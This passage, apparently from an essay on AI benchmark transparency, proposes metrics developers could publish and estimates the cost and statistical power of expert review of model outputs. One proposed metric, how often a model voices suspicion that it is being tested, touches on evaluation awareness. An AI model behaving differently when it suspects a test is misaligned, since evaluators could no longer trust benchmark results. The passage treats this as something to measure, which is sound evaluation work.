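- the agreement between graders, and any known faults in the answer key;
- how often the model voiced suspicion of a test.

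Outsiders can find some of this themselves, but only with effort. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that testers using Fable 5 in Claude Code had to search separate logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8.

A developer that keeps its test questions secret could still publish the score for each task, with the task identified by a number. Anyone could then calculate s and check whether a gap exceeds chance.

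The developer can report much of the list with almost no extra work because it already has the data. For example, Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting on FrontierCode, so it could report how often all five runs passed.

Labelling outputs costs more than generating them. Running 200 professional tasks five times each would cost about $4,000 at the $4 per task that Artificial Analysis reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. Checking all 1,000 outputs would take experts about 1,800 hours if they spent 109 minutes on each, as they did in GDPval. It would be cheaper to have experts check one run of each task, have a second expert repeat a fifth of those checks, and compare the remaining runs automatically. This would take about 436 hours of expert time, or $44,000 at $100 an hour.

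Examining fewer outputs gives weaker evidence about rare errors. If experts examine only 200 outputs and find no severe errors, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, they would have to examine 3,000 independent outputs and find no severe errors, which would take about 5,450 hours. Few customers could afford that, but the maintainers who wrote the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode spent more than 6,000 hours on them.
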